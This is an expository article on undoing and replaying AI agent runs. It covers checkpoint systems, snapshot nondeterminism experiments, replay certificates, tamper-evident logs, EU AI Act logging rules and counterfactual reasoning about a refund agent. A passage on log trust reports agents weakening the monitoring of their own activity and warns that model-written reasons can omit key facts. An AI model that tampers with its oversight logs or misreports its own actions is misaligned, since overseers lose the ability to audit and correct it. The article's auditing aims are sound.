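| Compensable | Nothing restores the old state, but a further action can make the result acceptable | Emailing the customer that the request is late, then sending a correction |
| Irreversible | No remedy exists, or it costs too much | Sending a payment that has since settled |

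Zhai and colleagues prove that no planning method can avoid the overhead of compensable actions that turn out to be wrong, or fully repair irreversible ones. This follows from their definitions, so the difficult part is assigning actions to classes. Their formula for the first class, that doing something twice has the same effect as doing it once, is too broad. It includes saving the 30-day policy over the old file, which changes the file even though saving it again has no further effect.

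The class of an action also depends on what someone saved beforehand, as with the overwritten policy. Some losses don't come from any single action. Staff could have taken the refund case out of the queue at any time, but they could not undo the passing of day 30. The shop can now only compensate the customer by making an exception.

AgentRewind is a system that lets an agent go back when it gets stuck. Each time the model is about to make a decision, it saves a checkpoint

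$$d_t = (c_t, s_t),$$

where $c_t$ is the agent's context and $s_t$ is the state of its workspace, the folder of files in which it works. To rewind, it restores both. It reverts changed files, brings back deleted ones and removes new ones. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, state that it can't undo network requests, calls to external services or changes to programs running outside the workspace. It does avoid repeating them, since it takes the earlier steps from its log instead of running them again. If the refund agent used AgentRewind, a rewind would restore the draft of a letter but leave the case in the staff queue.

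AgentRewind also adds notes from the failed attempt to the restored context. Ke (2026), in *Quine*, calls this "rollback without amnesia" and argues that agents need to undo their effects on the world while keeping what they have learned. On 82 engineering tasks, Zhuang and colleagues found that agents with AgentRewind completed more tasks than agents that carried on from where they were or started again with notes. But an investigator who wants to know what the agent would have done at an earlier point needs the original context without the notes, because an agent that has read about its own failure is in a different state.

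*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Amazon that combines an event journal with an undo journal. The software surrounding the model adds records to a list called the Log and never deletes them. It computes the model's context from the Log, so it can return to an earlier context by using fewer records. Before a file tool changes a file, the software saves the old contents in Git, a widely used program for tracking versions of files. A rewind restores the old contents and records this in the Log. Eisenach and colleagues proved that a saved file comes back exactly as it was, assuming Git returns the data it stored.

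L3M can't undo anything that has left the machine, such as a web request or code sent to another server, but it still lets agents take some of these actions without review. An action counts as "tame" if the software can undo it or if a person has limited in advance where it can reach, so a tame action may not be reversible. Old file contents are also lost eventually, when Git clears out its unused data.

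A crash can also leave a gap, since acting and recording the result are separate operations. Suppose an agent sends a payment and the machine fails before the confirmation reaches the Log. The Log then shows that the agent started the payment but not whether it went through. If the restarted software tries again, the customer may be paid twice, unless the payment service recognises the second request as a repeat.

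### Identical snapshots that ran differently

A snapshot can leave out something that matters even when everything seems accessible. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this on AgentCE-Bench, a simulated environment for agents in which tool calls can fail at random. The benchmark could not save and restore its state, so they added code to do this. They replaced the language model with a fixed procedure that made the correct tool calls and retried any that failed, so any difference between two runs had to come from the environment or from the way they restored it.

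The researchers first switched off the random failures. For each state, they restored five copies and compared their hashes, which are short values computed from all the data in a file. If two snapshots differ anywhere, their hashes will almost certainly differ. All 108 distinct states passed, as did 17 more that a model had produced. When the researchers deliberately changed one field in a snapshot, the hash changed in all 45 attempts.

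They then let tool calls fail 5% or 20% of the time and tested 24 states. The hashes of the five restored copies still matched, but the copies now behaved differently from one another in 17 states at the 5% failure rate and in 22 at the 20% rate.

This happened because the environment drew random numbers to decide which calls would fail, and the snapshot didn't record how far through the sequence the environment had got. The hash covered only what was in the snapshot, so checking it couldn't reveal that something was missing.

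Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated the experiment with seeds to test whether that would solve this. The table shows in how many of the 24 states the tool calls differed.

| Comparison | 5% failure rate | 20% failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original run and a fresh run with the same seed | 0 | 0 |
| Original run and a state rebuilt by repeating the recorded steps | 0 | 0 |
| Original run and a restored snapshot, with the same seed | 9 | 20 |
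| Original run and a restored snapshot, with no seed | 14 | 21 |
| Original run and a snapshot that includes the position in the random sequence | 0 | 0 |
| Five restored copies with the same seed, compared with one another | 0 | 0 |

With the same seed, the five restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 and 20 of the 24 states. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a seed produces the numbers 0.62, 0.03, 0.77 and 0.48, and a tool call fails if its number is below 0.05. The original run makes two calls before the snapshot, and the second fails. It then makes two more calls after the snapshot, using 0.77 and 0.48, and both succeed. Every copy restored with the same seed starts again from 0.62 and 0.03, so its second call after the snapshot fails.

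A developer who checks a snapshot by restoring it several times and comparing the results would therefore conclude that it works. They would find the error only by comparing the results with the original run, or with a state rebuilt separately from the recorded steps. The divergence rates of 38% and 83% were close to the 45% and 84% that Pakhomov and Nijkamp calculated for unrelated random sequences, so the seed was hardly better than no seed for predicting which calls would fail.

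After seeing results from a single seed, the researchers added a comparison with a separate seed for each state. They made it their main result once they knew both results. With the single seed, the restored snapshots did even worse, differing from the original in 18 and 24 states. The 24 states were not a random sample, so the percentages describe only this test.

In every comparison, both runs ended with the same final result because the procedure retried each failed call until it succeeded, so comparing only final results would have revealed no problem. A language model might instead respond to a failed call by doing something else, and the experiment doesn't measure how often that would happen. This could have happened with the refund agent if its order lookup sometimes timed out and a timeout sent the case to staff.

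A second environment, AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, had a different fault. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored its database files, but the program kept using a copy in memory and reported no error. They noticed only because they compared the restored state with the saved one. After they reset the copy in memory, all 25 restored runs matched.

### Replay certificates

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who draws conclusions from a restored run should first publish a replay certificate. This is the measured rate at which restored runs agree with the original, or with a separately run reference, under a fixed test procedure. For the faulty snapshots, the certificate would show agreement in 15 of 24 states at the lower failure rate and 4 of 24 at the higher one. The repaired snapshots agreed in all 24 at both rates. Even if the 24 states had been a random sample, perfect agreement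 would still have been consistent with a true divergence rate of up to 14%. A certificate applies only to the procedure that produced it, since another procedure might use a part of the state that the first did not.

The evidence a certificate needs depends on the claim it supports. A pathwise claim is about one exact course of events, such as "this restored run repeats what the refund agent did on day 28". It requires exact replay, in which the restored run uses the same random numbers as the original and matches it at every step. A distributional claim is about how often each outcome occurs, such as "from this point, the agent escalates about 20% of the time". Individual runs may differ, as long as the frequencies of a chosen outcome agree within a margin the investigator set beforehand.

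The snapshot that lacks the random number generator's position fails the first test, but it could well pass the second, because tool calls still fail 5% or 20% of the time if each restored run gets fresh random numbers. Copies that share a seed count as only one run, as do repeated replays of a single model call. The original run on day 28 had only one outcome, so the shop would need repeated runs from a separately rebuilt reference state to check a frequency.

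When an agent uses a provider's model, it may be possible to reproduce only the distribution of its outputs, not an exact output. Pakhomov and Nijkamp resent three requests to a hosted model with identical text and seeds, and none of the four replies they could compare matched the original. On a server they controlled, all 34 calls matched exactly. The hosted test was very small, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the provider had used the seed.

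### Whether the log can be trusted

A restored run can match the log perfectly and still misrepresent what happened if the log is wrong. Most gaps in logs don't come from tampering. Chronicle records only the calls that developers mark, so an unmarked call to the clock runs live during a replay and returns today's date. If the refund run is replayed on day 60, the agent could then treat the purchase as 60 days old. L3M adds short, model-dependent notes to each model request but leaves them out of the Log, so the Log alone isn't enough to reproduce a request exactly.

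Other gaps are deliberate. Chronicle removes passwords and personal data from its recordings before storing them, so a replay can use only what is left. If the shop's software had removed the purchase date as personal data, nobody could check from the log that the customer was on day 28. The shop could remove the name and keep the date, but it has to decide before it knows what a dispute will be about. Some model providers also return only a summary of the reasoning a model writes before its answer, or leave it out entirely, so the shop's log can't contain the full text.

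Somebody might also alter a log afterwards. A common defence is to include in each entry a hash of the previous entry, so that changing one entry breaks the chain from that point on. Git does this with its saved versions. Whoever controls the whole log can still recompute all the hashes, so somebody else should hold a copy of the latest hash. A chain of hashes also cannot detect an entry that was false or incomplete when the software wrote it, just as the matching hashes in the snapshot experiment could not reveal the missing random position.

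An agent should not be able to write to its own log. In L3M, only the surrounding software writes the Log, and the agents' ordinary permissions don't let them change it. Eisenach and colleagues' guarantees don't cover L3M's unrestricted shell, which runs commands outside these limits. rr offers less protection because part of it runs inside the program it records, and O'Callahan and colleagues assume this program won't try to interfere. That assumption is reasonable for a browser with a bug, but less so for an agent that can write and run code. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring of their own activity.

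Some records come from the agent itself, such as the notes AgentRewind carries over from a failed attempt or the reasons an L3M agent gives a reviewer for a risky action. Eisenach and colleagues warn that a reason written by a model can leave out where a value came from. These texts are better evidence of what the model wrote than of what happened. The shop can check them against records the agent had no part in writing. If the agent noted that it had emailed the customer but the mail server has no such message, the shop should rely on the server's records.

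### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act will make logging a legal requirement for systems it classes as high-risk. These systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* lists three purposes to which the events must be relevant: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and monitoring its operation.

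The Act's "provider" is the company that develops a system or puts its name on it, which may not be the company that supplies the underlying model. *Article 19*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. The same six-month minimum applies to deployers, the organisations that use the system, according to a guide from the aai-institute.

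None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as recruitment, credit assessment and law enforcement. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. A system on the market before its date will generally fall under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

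The shop's refund agent probably isn't high-risk, so these duties wouldn't cover it. A bank that used a similar agent to decide who gets a loan would have to keep logs, but for most systems the Act specifies the logs' purposes, not which fields they must contain. The bank's log could serve all three purposes without the random numbers, the full context or the copy of the customer database needed for a replay.

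## What "it would have done otherwise" means

Suppose the shop restores the refund agent to its state just before the search, with the same random numbers it used on day 28. The shop removes the 14-day policy from the store the agent searches, leaves the 30-day one, and runs the agent from there. The customer gets a refund. The shop might conclude that the customer would have received a refund on day 28 if the search had returned the current policy. This is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened in this particular run had something been different.

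Philosophers have long disagreed about what makes such claims true if the world is deterministic. A program whose inputs and random numbers are fixed raises the same problem on a small scale. The search on day 28 could only have returned the old policy, given everything that came before it. We can suppose that it returned the current one only if we change something earlier or the rules the program follows.

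### Four ways out of a puzzle

Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, states the problem as an argument about someone who did not blink at a certain moment but could have. It has three premises. Past is the premise that if this person had blinked, the distant past would have been exactly the same. Laws is the premise that the laws of nature would still have been true in that case. Closure is the premise that if certain things would have been true, anything that follows from them would also have been true.

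Under determinism, the distant past and the laws together entail everything that happens, including that the person did not blink. Closure then implies that if they had blinked, they would not have blinked. The general conclusion, which Dorr calls Triviality, is that every actual truth would still have been true if the person had blinked.

One response is to accept Triviality and say that these counterfactuals make no sense in a deterministic world. Dorr replies that people reason about deterministic systems perfectly well. People shown a row of dominoes can work out which ones would ring a bell if they fell, without first needing to know whether the laws are deterministic.

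Closure is harder to give up than it looks, because its odd results involve impossible suppositions, such as "if I were a poached egg", or infinite sets of premises. Dorr's argument needs only a possible supposition, one statement about the past and one statement of the laws. Gallow's *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking* nevertheless defends a theory on which neither the laws nor the initial conditions would have been different. Given Dorr's argument, anyone who accepts both Laws and Past and rejects Triviality has to reject Closure. Most philosophers reject Laws or Past instead.

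### A small miracle

David Lewis rejected Laws in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979). On his account, if the person had blinked, history would have been exactly the same until shortly beforehand. Then a small miracle, meaning a local exception to the actual laws, would have occurred, probably in the person's head. After that, everything would have obeyed the laws again.

The halving machine divides its state by two at each step and rounds down, so from 5 it goes to 2 and then 1. Suppose it had been at 2 after two steps instead. On Lewis's approach, it still begins at 5 and reaches 2 after one step, but then breaks its rule once and stays at 2. At the third step it follows the rule again and goes to 1.

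People usually reason this way. Someone who says "If John had forgotten breakfast today, it would have been the first time in months" assumes the earlier months stay as they were. Lewis also wanted the theory to explain why later events depend on earlier ones and not the other way round. Elga, in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, argues that the theory often fails to explain this because of how irreversible processes behave.

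Dorr's main objection concerns an imaginary philosopher, Frank, who has spent his career defending a law that is in fact true and deterministic. Frank is taking part in a debate, and nobody has put a glass of water on his lectern. If the past would have been the same whatever anyone did, putting a glass there would have required an exception to the law. So if someone had given Frank a glass of water, his whole career would have rested on a mistake, a conclusion Dorr finds absurd.

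Defenders of miracles can reply that we hold fixed something slightly weaker than the laws. *On the Plurality of Counterfactuals* (Holguín and Teitel, 2024) describes this reply as the claim that the laws would still have been true apart from the occasional small, local exception. This explains why we expect the glass to stay on the lectern and not float away. But it doesn't help Frank, because Nancy believes in exactly these isolated exceptions.

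Dorr finds a similar story about the past much less troubling. A statement about the early universe that ruled out a glass of water on one lectern would have to give the positions of countless particles to so many decimal places that nobody could write it down or spend a career defending it.

Dorr also uses a betting case from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. Alice is confident that a particular deterministic law is true. She must either affirm or deny it, and she cares only about saying something true. Suppose the past would be the same whichever she does. If the law would be true were she to affirm it, then the law and the past together entail that she affirms it. If she denied it instead, the law would have to be false, so her denial would be true. Denying the law therefore can't turn out worse than affirming it, and it turns out better if the law would be false either way. Under causal decision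 theory, which ranks actions by what would happen if one took them, Alice should then deny a law she believes. Dorr blames the assumption about the past, whereas Ahmed blames the decision theory. The case is strong evidence against combining the two, but weaker evidence against either one alone.

These objections matter less for software, because a program's rule is not a law of nature. A developer with a debugger can pause the halving machine and change its state from 1 to 2, which breaks the program's rule but no law of physics.

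### A slightly different past

Dorr rejects Past and thinks that if the person had blinked, the laws would have held throughout and history would have been different all the way back. The differences would have been microscopic and negligible until shortly before the blink.

Lewis had doubted that this was possible, because small differences tend to grow into large ones. Dorr replies that the leading deterministic theories in physics are continuous. Let $\Phi(x,p)$ be the state that a state $p$ turns into after a time $x$, and let $d$ measure how different two states are. For any length of time $t$ and any margin $\varepsilon$, every initial state $p'$ that is close enough to $p$ satisfies

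$$d(\Phi(x,p'),\,\Phi(x,p)) < \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } x \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } t.$$

As long as the past is finite, some lawful histories stay as close to the actual one as we like until just before the blink.

Some of these histories also have to include the blink, and the growth of small differences makes this more plausible. Histories that are almost identical when a roulette wheel starts to spin can end with the ball on any number. Dorr argues that the firing of neurons is similar, so some of the nearby histories should lead to a blink. The argument relies partly on a conjecture from statistical mechanics that once we know the large-scale present, knowing the large-scale past barely helps us predict the large-scale future. Dorr thinks the conjecture is plausible but doesn't expect a proof soon.

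Some suppositions need a bigger change. For a large comet to have hit Washington yesterday, its path would have had to be different for weeks or years. Astronomers would probably have seen it coming, and officials might have evacuated the city. Dorr suggests we may still be able to hold the Earth's history roughly fixed and vary only the comet's.

Another objection is that if the past would have been different had the person blinked, the blink would seem to cause changes in the past. Dorr points out that Lewis has the same problem on a smaller scale, since his miracle happens shortly before the blink. Both therefore have to say that one event can depend counterfactually on another without being its effect.

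Dorr's solution does not work for a digital machine. The halving machine's states are whole numbers, so it has no starting state that is almost 5. To be at 2 after two steps, it must begin at 8, 9, 10 or 11. The closest of these to 5 is 8 if we compare the numbers, but 9 if we count how many binary digits change, because 0101 differs from 1000 in three places and from 1001 in two. Likewise, a negligible change in the program's data can't make the refund agent's search return a different policy. That would require a deleted file, a differently worded query or a changed ranking, and any of these might also affect what the agent does later.

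### Reasoning back from the change

A backtracking counterfactual keeps the rules intact and changes earlier conditions to fit the supposed difference. Dorr's cautious version allows only negligible changes until shortly before the event, while other versions allow large ones.

Dorr takes an example from a paper by Jackson. Someone is standing at a tenth-floor window above a concrete pavement and has no wish to die. They could truthfully say in one conversation that if they had jumped, they would have been killed, and in another that if they had jumped, it would only have been because someone had put up a safety net. The two statements can't both be true in the same conversation.

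The second statement, however, gives us no information about the danger of jumping. In *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022) accept this and argue that the two kinds of counterfactual have different uses. They recommend backtracking for diagnosis, where we ask how the past would have had to be different for the present to be different, and the other kind for asking what an event causes. They cite psychological experiments in which people backtracked more when asked about the causes of an imagined event, and mostly did not when asked about its effects.

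Holguín and Teitel think ordinary and backtracking counterfactuals differ in degree. Someone in New York who says, "If we were at Wimbledon right now, we'd be watching the tennis," is assuming that they would have made travel plans earlier. If the past had been the same until a second ago, they would be bewildered by their sudden arrival. So even an ordinary counterfactual changes some of the past, and a backtracking one changes more.

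They also give examples in which people hold neither the laws nor the past fixed. It seems natural to say that if Jesus had performed most of the feats described in the Bible, he would have had to have magical powers. Yet physics permits a series of very unlikely gusts of wind that would let someone walk on water. Holguín and Teitel conclude that what we hold fixed depends on context, and that no general rule favouring the laws or the past is correct. An investigator should therefore say which facts they are holding fixed. "If the search had returned the current policy" could mean that staff had deleted the old file weeks earlier, or that someone swapped the text as it reached the agent.

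### Pearl's three steps and a rival

The computer scientist Judea Pearl turned the idea of a small miracle into a calculation. It uses a structural causal model, which consists of background variables that come from outside the model and equations that determine everything else. von Kügelgen and colleagues give an example with three equations:

$$X := U_X, \qquad Y := X + U_Y, \qquad Z := X + Y + U_Z$$

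Suppose we observe that $X=1$, $Y=2$ and $Z=2$, and want to know what would have happened if $Y$ had been 3. Pearl's method has three steps:

1. Infer the background conditions from what happened. Here they must be $U_X=1$, $U_Y=1$ and $U_Z=-1$.
2. Intervene by replacing the equation for $Y$ with $Y := 3$ and leaving the others alone.
3. Compute forward with the same background conditions, which gives $X=1$ and $Z=1+3-1=3$.

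If the observations don't determine the background conditions, the first step gives a probability for each possibility, and the third carries these probabilities forward.

Backtracking keeps all three equations, so $X + U_Y$ has to equal 3. Infinitely many combinations of $X$ and $U_Y$ satisfy this, and they lead to different values of $Z$.

| | $U_X$ | $U_Y$ | $U_Z$ | $X$ | $Y$ | $Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
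| What happened | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Intervention | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Backtracking, changing only $U_Y$ | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Backtracking, changing only $U_X$ | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Backtracking, changing both equally | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1 | 1.5 | 3 | 3.5 |

To choose among them, von Kügelgen and colleagues add a distribution $P_B(\mathbf{u}^* \mid \mathbf{u})$, which gives the probability of each alternative set of background conditions $\mathbf{u}^*$ when the actual ones are $\mathbf{u}$. In the example they use bell curves centred on the actual values, with variances $\sigma_X^2$ and $\sigma_Y^2$ for the first two variables. The expected value of $Z$ is then

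$$3 + \frac{r}{1+r}, \qquad r = \frac{\sigma_X^2}{\sigma_Y^2}.$$

If both variables are equally free to change, $r$ is 1 and the answer is 3.5. The answer approaches 3 if $U_X$ hardly ever changes, and 4 if $U_Y$ hardly ever changes. The modeller can't determine $r$ from the data, because it depends on which alternative worlds the modeller counts as close to the actual one.

Backtracking also gives no answer when the supposition contradicts the model's rules. If the model includes the equation $Y := X$, no background conditions can make $Y$ differ from $X$, whereas an intervention can always set them to different values. Von Kügelgen and colleagues sketch a combined method that gives each equation a switch, so that a modeller can choose which equations may be broken.

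Backtracking also can't show the direction of causation. Suppose one program copies a background value to $X$ and then copies $X$ to $Y$, another copies it to $Y$ and then to $X$, and a third copies it to both separately. $X$ and $Y$ are always equal in all three, so the programs give identical answers to every backtracking question. To tell them apart, someone has to intervene on $X$ and see whether $Y$ changes. In the refund case, if every request the agent marks as late also ends up with staff, backtracking can't show whether the mark causes this.

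### Choosing what to hold fixed

*Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) defines causation in a way that works with or without backtracking. Roughly, A is a cause of B if both happened and there is some true fact C such that, if A had not happened and C had still been true, B would not have happened. A must also contain nothing unnecessary.

Holding the fact C fixed deals with backup causes. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it. But if we remove Suzy's throw and hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, the bottle stays intact, so Suzy's throw is a cause. The same reasoning applies to the refund request if a rule about large refunds would have sent it to staff anyway. If we hold fixed that this rule never came into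 play, the judgement that the request was late counts as a cause.

Halpern and Pass then allow backtracking. Suppose that in the closest situation where Billy doesn't throw, neither child throws. The bottle then stays intact, so Billy's throw also counts as a cause. If we also hold fixed the background conditions that led both children to throw, Billy's throw no longer counts as a cause. By fixing all, some or none of the background conditions, an investigator can rule out backtracking, limit it or allow it freely.

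This makes the choice explicit, but the investigator still has to work out which choice is right. They also need to know the facts they hold fixed, and for a past run, whether they can know them depends on the log.

### Claims about a single run

A more basic objection is that nobody can observe both what happened and what would have happened instead. Pearl's framework gives joint probabilities for outcomes under two such incompatible conditions. Von Kügelgen and colleagues note that some researchers, including the statistician Philip Dawid, regard statements about these probabilities as fundamentally unscientific.

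Suppose the shop runs its agent thousands of times with each policy, and half the runs escalate under each. The policy may make no difference to any run, or it may reverse every run, so that each one that escalates under one policy would have produced a refund under the other. The frequencies would be the same either way, so collecting more runs can't show whether the policy changed the outcome for the customer on day 28.

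Software partly avoids this problem. The shop can restore an agent and run it twice from the same state with the same random numbers, whereas a doctor can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it at the same moment. If each restore is exact, the shop can observe both outcomes. The comparison still depends on a noise model, which determines what counts as the same random draw when the two runs have different probabilities. If the shop has lost part of the original state, Dawid's objection still applies to anything that depended on the lost part.

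### When several pasts fit

Pearl's first step can leave more than one possible set of background conditions. If the halving machine is at 1 after two steps, it began at 4, 5, 6 or 7. One counterfactual claim about this machine is that if it had begun one higher, the result would have been different.

| Actual start | Remainders dropped | One higher | Result from there | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
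| 4 | 0, 0 | 5 | 1 | No |
| 5 | 1, 0 | 6 | 1 | No |
| 6 | 0, 1 | 7 | 1 | No |
| 7 | 1, 1 | 8 | 2 | Yes |

The claim is true only if the machine began at 7. Someone who doesn't know where it began could respond in three ways.

We could accept a counterfactual only if it is true for every past that fits the evidence. This matches the usual definition of knowledge, which Halpern and Pass adopt, where someone knows a statement if it is true in every situation they consider possible. By this standard, we don't know whether the result would have been different. But we know it would have been different if the machine had begun four higher, because starting at 8, 9, 10 or 11 always leads to 2.

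They could instead give a probability. If all the starting states were equally likely beforehand, the claim has a probability of 1/4. If 5 had a prior probability of 1/2 and every other start 1/30, as in the earlier example, it falls to

$$\frac{1/30}{1/2 + 3 \times 1/30} = \frac{1}{18},$$

or about 5.6%.

The third response is to refuse to answer without a log. The machine had only one starting state, so the claim is either true or false of that run, and a probability describes only what the investigator knows. A partial log with a single remainder of 0 would be enough to show that the claim is false, but showing that it is true takes both remainders. Demanding a log in every case is too strict, though, because the final state alone is enough to answer the question about starting four higher.

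A sensible procedure is to check all the compatible pasts first and give an answer if they all lead to the same one. If they don't, a probability is useful when the prior comes from good evidence, such as records of how the operator usually starts the machine. Without such evidence, the investigator should list the compatible pasts and say what follows from each.

The refund case has this structure too if we can't tell from the log which policy the agent read. Suppose the shop claims that the customer would have received a refund if the agent had read the 30-day policy. If the agent read the 14-day policy, the claim may well be true. If it read the 30-day policy, the claim is false, because the customer didn't receive a refund.

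### Running forward from an edited state

Some questions don't require inference about the past. If the halving machine is at 1 and someone changes its state to 3, it will next go to 1, wherever it began. Likewise, if the shop has a complete snapshot of its agent, it can change something and run the agent forward, because the snapshot already contains what the shop would otherwise have to infer in Pearl's first step.

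The result shows what the agent does from that edited state with the inputs the shop supplies. It is evidence about day 28 only if the snapshot matches the agent's state that day, so a replay certificate compares restored runs with the original.

An edit can also create a state that the system could never reach by itself. After two steps, the halving machine can only be at 0, 1, 2 or 3. If a developer set it to 11 then, it would continue to 5, 2, 1 and 0. This correctly shows how the rule acts on 11, but no unedited run would be at 11 after two steps.

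Such a state may be harder to spot with an agent. Suppose the shop's snapshot comes from after the search, when the agent has already written that the request is late because the limit is 14 days. If the shop now replaces the policy in the context with the 30-day one, the agent's note contradicts the policy, which would hardly ever happen in an ordinary run. The agent may react to this contradiction, for example by escalating the case. The shop would then learn little about what the agent would have done with the right policy from the start.

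The shop can avoid this by going back to before the search, changing the policy store and letting the software run. The program's own rules then produce everything after the change. The changed store must be realistic. A store with only the current policy is realistic because staff could have deleted the old file at any time. Patching, in which researchers copy internal values from one run of a model into another, can also create combinations that no input would produce.

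### When small errors grow

An investigator who has to estimate the original state may reconstruct what happened accurately and still get the counterfactual wrong. *When Counterfactual Reasoning Fails* (Aalaila, Großmann et al., 2025) tested this on simulated systems, including two chaotic ones, in which tiny differences grow rapidly.

One of the chaotic systems was the Lorenz system, whose three equations were originally a simplified model of air circulation. The researchers simulated a run with random disturbances and recorded it with measurement errors. They estimated the hidden states, the equations' parameters and the disturbances from these noisy observations. They then asked what would have happened if the first coordinate had started 0.0001 higher, and computed the run forward using the estimated disturbances.

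The researchers compared the computed paths with a reference path that started from the same shifted point. The computed paths moved away from the reference around step 500 with the true parameters and around step 300 with estimated ones. When the researchers drew the parameters from the range that fitted the data, the paths separated around step 10. Yet in each case their reconstruction of the original run was accurate. Results were similar for the Rössler system, which is also chaotic. In a non-chaotic model of population growth, the computed paths stayed much closer to the reference.

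The reference path leaves out the random disturbances, which Pearl's method would carry over from the original run. Even perfect counterfactual reasoning would therefore have diverged from the reference path eventually, so the step numbers aren't exact limits on how far ahead such reasoning works. The comparison between parameter settings is more informative because the reference path was the same each time. The paths diverged earlier when the parameters were uncertain.

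Small differences grow rapidly in a chaotic system. This helps Dorr's account by making it plausible that an almost identical past could have led to a blink, but it also means that an investigator whose estimate of the past is slightly wrong can reach the wrong answer. An exact snapshot of a digital system avoids this problem because it contains no measurement error. If the shop has to piece together its agent's state from partial records, it could correctly reproduce the escalation and still be wrong about what the agent would have done with the other policy.

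## Counterfactuals for outputs drawn at random

Even if the shop has an exact snapshot of its agent from day 28 and knows the model's probabilities under either policy, it may not be able to tell what the agent would have done with the current policy. The probabilities show how often each outcome occurs over many runs, but the outcome of a single run also depends on how the software turns random numbers into choices.

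To keep the arithmetic short, let the agent make one random choice after reading the policy, with these invented probabilities:

| Policy the agent reads | Deny | Approve | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated (14 days) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Current (30 days) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

On day 28 the agent read the outdated policy and escalated the request.

These figures are enough to predict the effect of an intervention. If the shop replaced the outdated policy for 1,000 similar requests, approvals would rise from about 300 to about 500, and denials would fall by the same amount. About 200 requests would still go to staff, though they might not be the same requests as before.

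### One random number, two answers

If the sampler draws one random number and picks the action whose range contains it, as in the toy support agent, someone has to choose the order of the ranges.

| Order | Policy | Deny | Approve | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deny, approve, escalate | Outdated | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.8 to 1 |
| | Current | 0 to 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.8 to 1 |
| Deny, escalate, approve | Outdated | 0 to 0.5 | 0.7 to 1 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
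| | Current | 0 to 0.3 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.3 to 0.5 |

If the order is deny, approve, escalate, the random number on day 28 must have been between 0.8 and 1. That range also leads to escalation under the current policy, so the agent would still have escalated. If the order is deny, escalate, approve, the number must have been between 0.5 and 0.7. Every number in that range leads to approval under the current policy, so the customer would certainly have received a refund.

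Both samplers give each action exactly the right probability under each policy, so no number of ordinary test runs could tell them apart. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) shows the same thing with an example of four outcomes. Single-run counterfactuals are non-identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data can't determine them.

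A sampler in effect pairs each outcome under one policy with an outcome under the other. *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues, 2021) describes this pairing as a coupling, a joint distribution that leaves each policy's own probabilities unchanged. In one coupling the two outcomes are independent, as when the shop reruns the agent with fresh noise. The original escalation then gives no information about the second run, which approves with probability 0.5, denies with 0.3 and escalates with 0.2.

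### The Gumbel-max trick as a race

Another common sampler gives every action its own random number. This is the Gumbel-max trick, which the DiFR checker also relied on to verify recorded tokens. For each action $i$, the sampler draws a number $u_i$ between 0 and 1, computes $g_i = -\log(-\log u_i)$, and picks the action with the largest value of

$$\log p_i + g_i.$$

The values $g_i$ follow what statisticians call the Gumbel distribution.

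It's easiest to see why this works by treating the draw as a race. Let $w_i = -\log u_i$, which is a random waiting time with an average of 1. Then $\log p_i + g_i$ equals $\log(p_i/w_i)$, so the action with the largest total is also the one with the smallest $w_i/p_i$. We can think of $w_i/p_i$ as the action's finishing time. The chance that action $i$ has not finished by time $t$ is $\exp(-p_i t)$, so its chance of finishing first is

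$$\int_0^\infty p_i \exp(-p_i t) \prod_{j \neq i} \exp(-p_j t)\,dt = p_i \int_0^\infty \exp(-t)\,dt = p_i.$$

The middle step uses the fact that the probabilities add up to 1. If the speeds $p_i$ don't add up to 1, an action's chance of winning is its speed divided by the sum of all the speeds.

We can work out what the agent would have done under the other policy by keeping the waiting times and changing the probabilities. Suppose the waiting times on day 28 were 1.0 for denial, 0.6 for approval and 0.2 for escalation. The finishing times are then 2.0, 2.0 and 1.0 under the outdated policy, and 3.3, 1.2 and 1.0 under the current one. Escalation finishes first in both cases, so the agent would have escalated under either policy. If approval's waiting time had been 0.4, its finishing time would have been 1.3 under the outdated policy and 0.8 under the current one, so the agent would have approved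 the refund only under the current policy.

We can now work out how likely each answer is for a run that escalated. Escalation has the same speed under both policies. To win both races it has to beat denial at the speed of 0.5 that denial has under the outdated policy, and approval at the speed of 0.5 that approval has under the current one. The probability of this is

$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.5 + 0.5} = \frac{1}{6}.$$

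The probability of escalating under the outdated policy is 1/5, so a run that escalated under it would also have escalated under the current policy with probability $(1/6)/(1/5) = 5/6$. Denial can't replace escalation, because it lost to escalation under the outdated policy and is slower under the current one. The remaining 1/6 is therefore the probability of approval.

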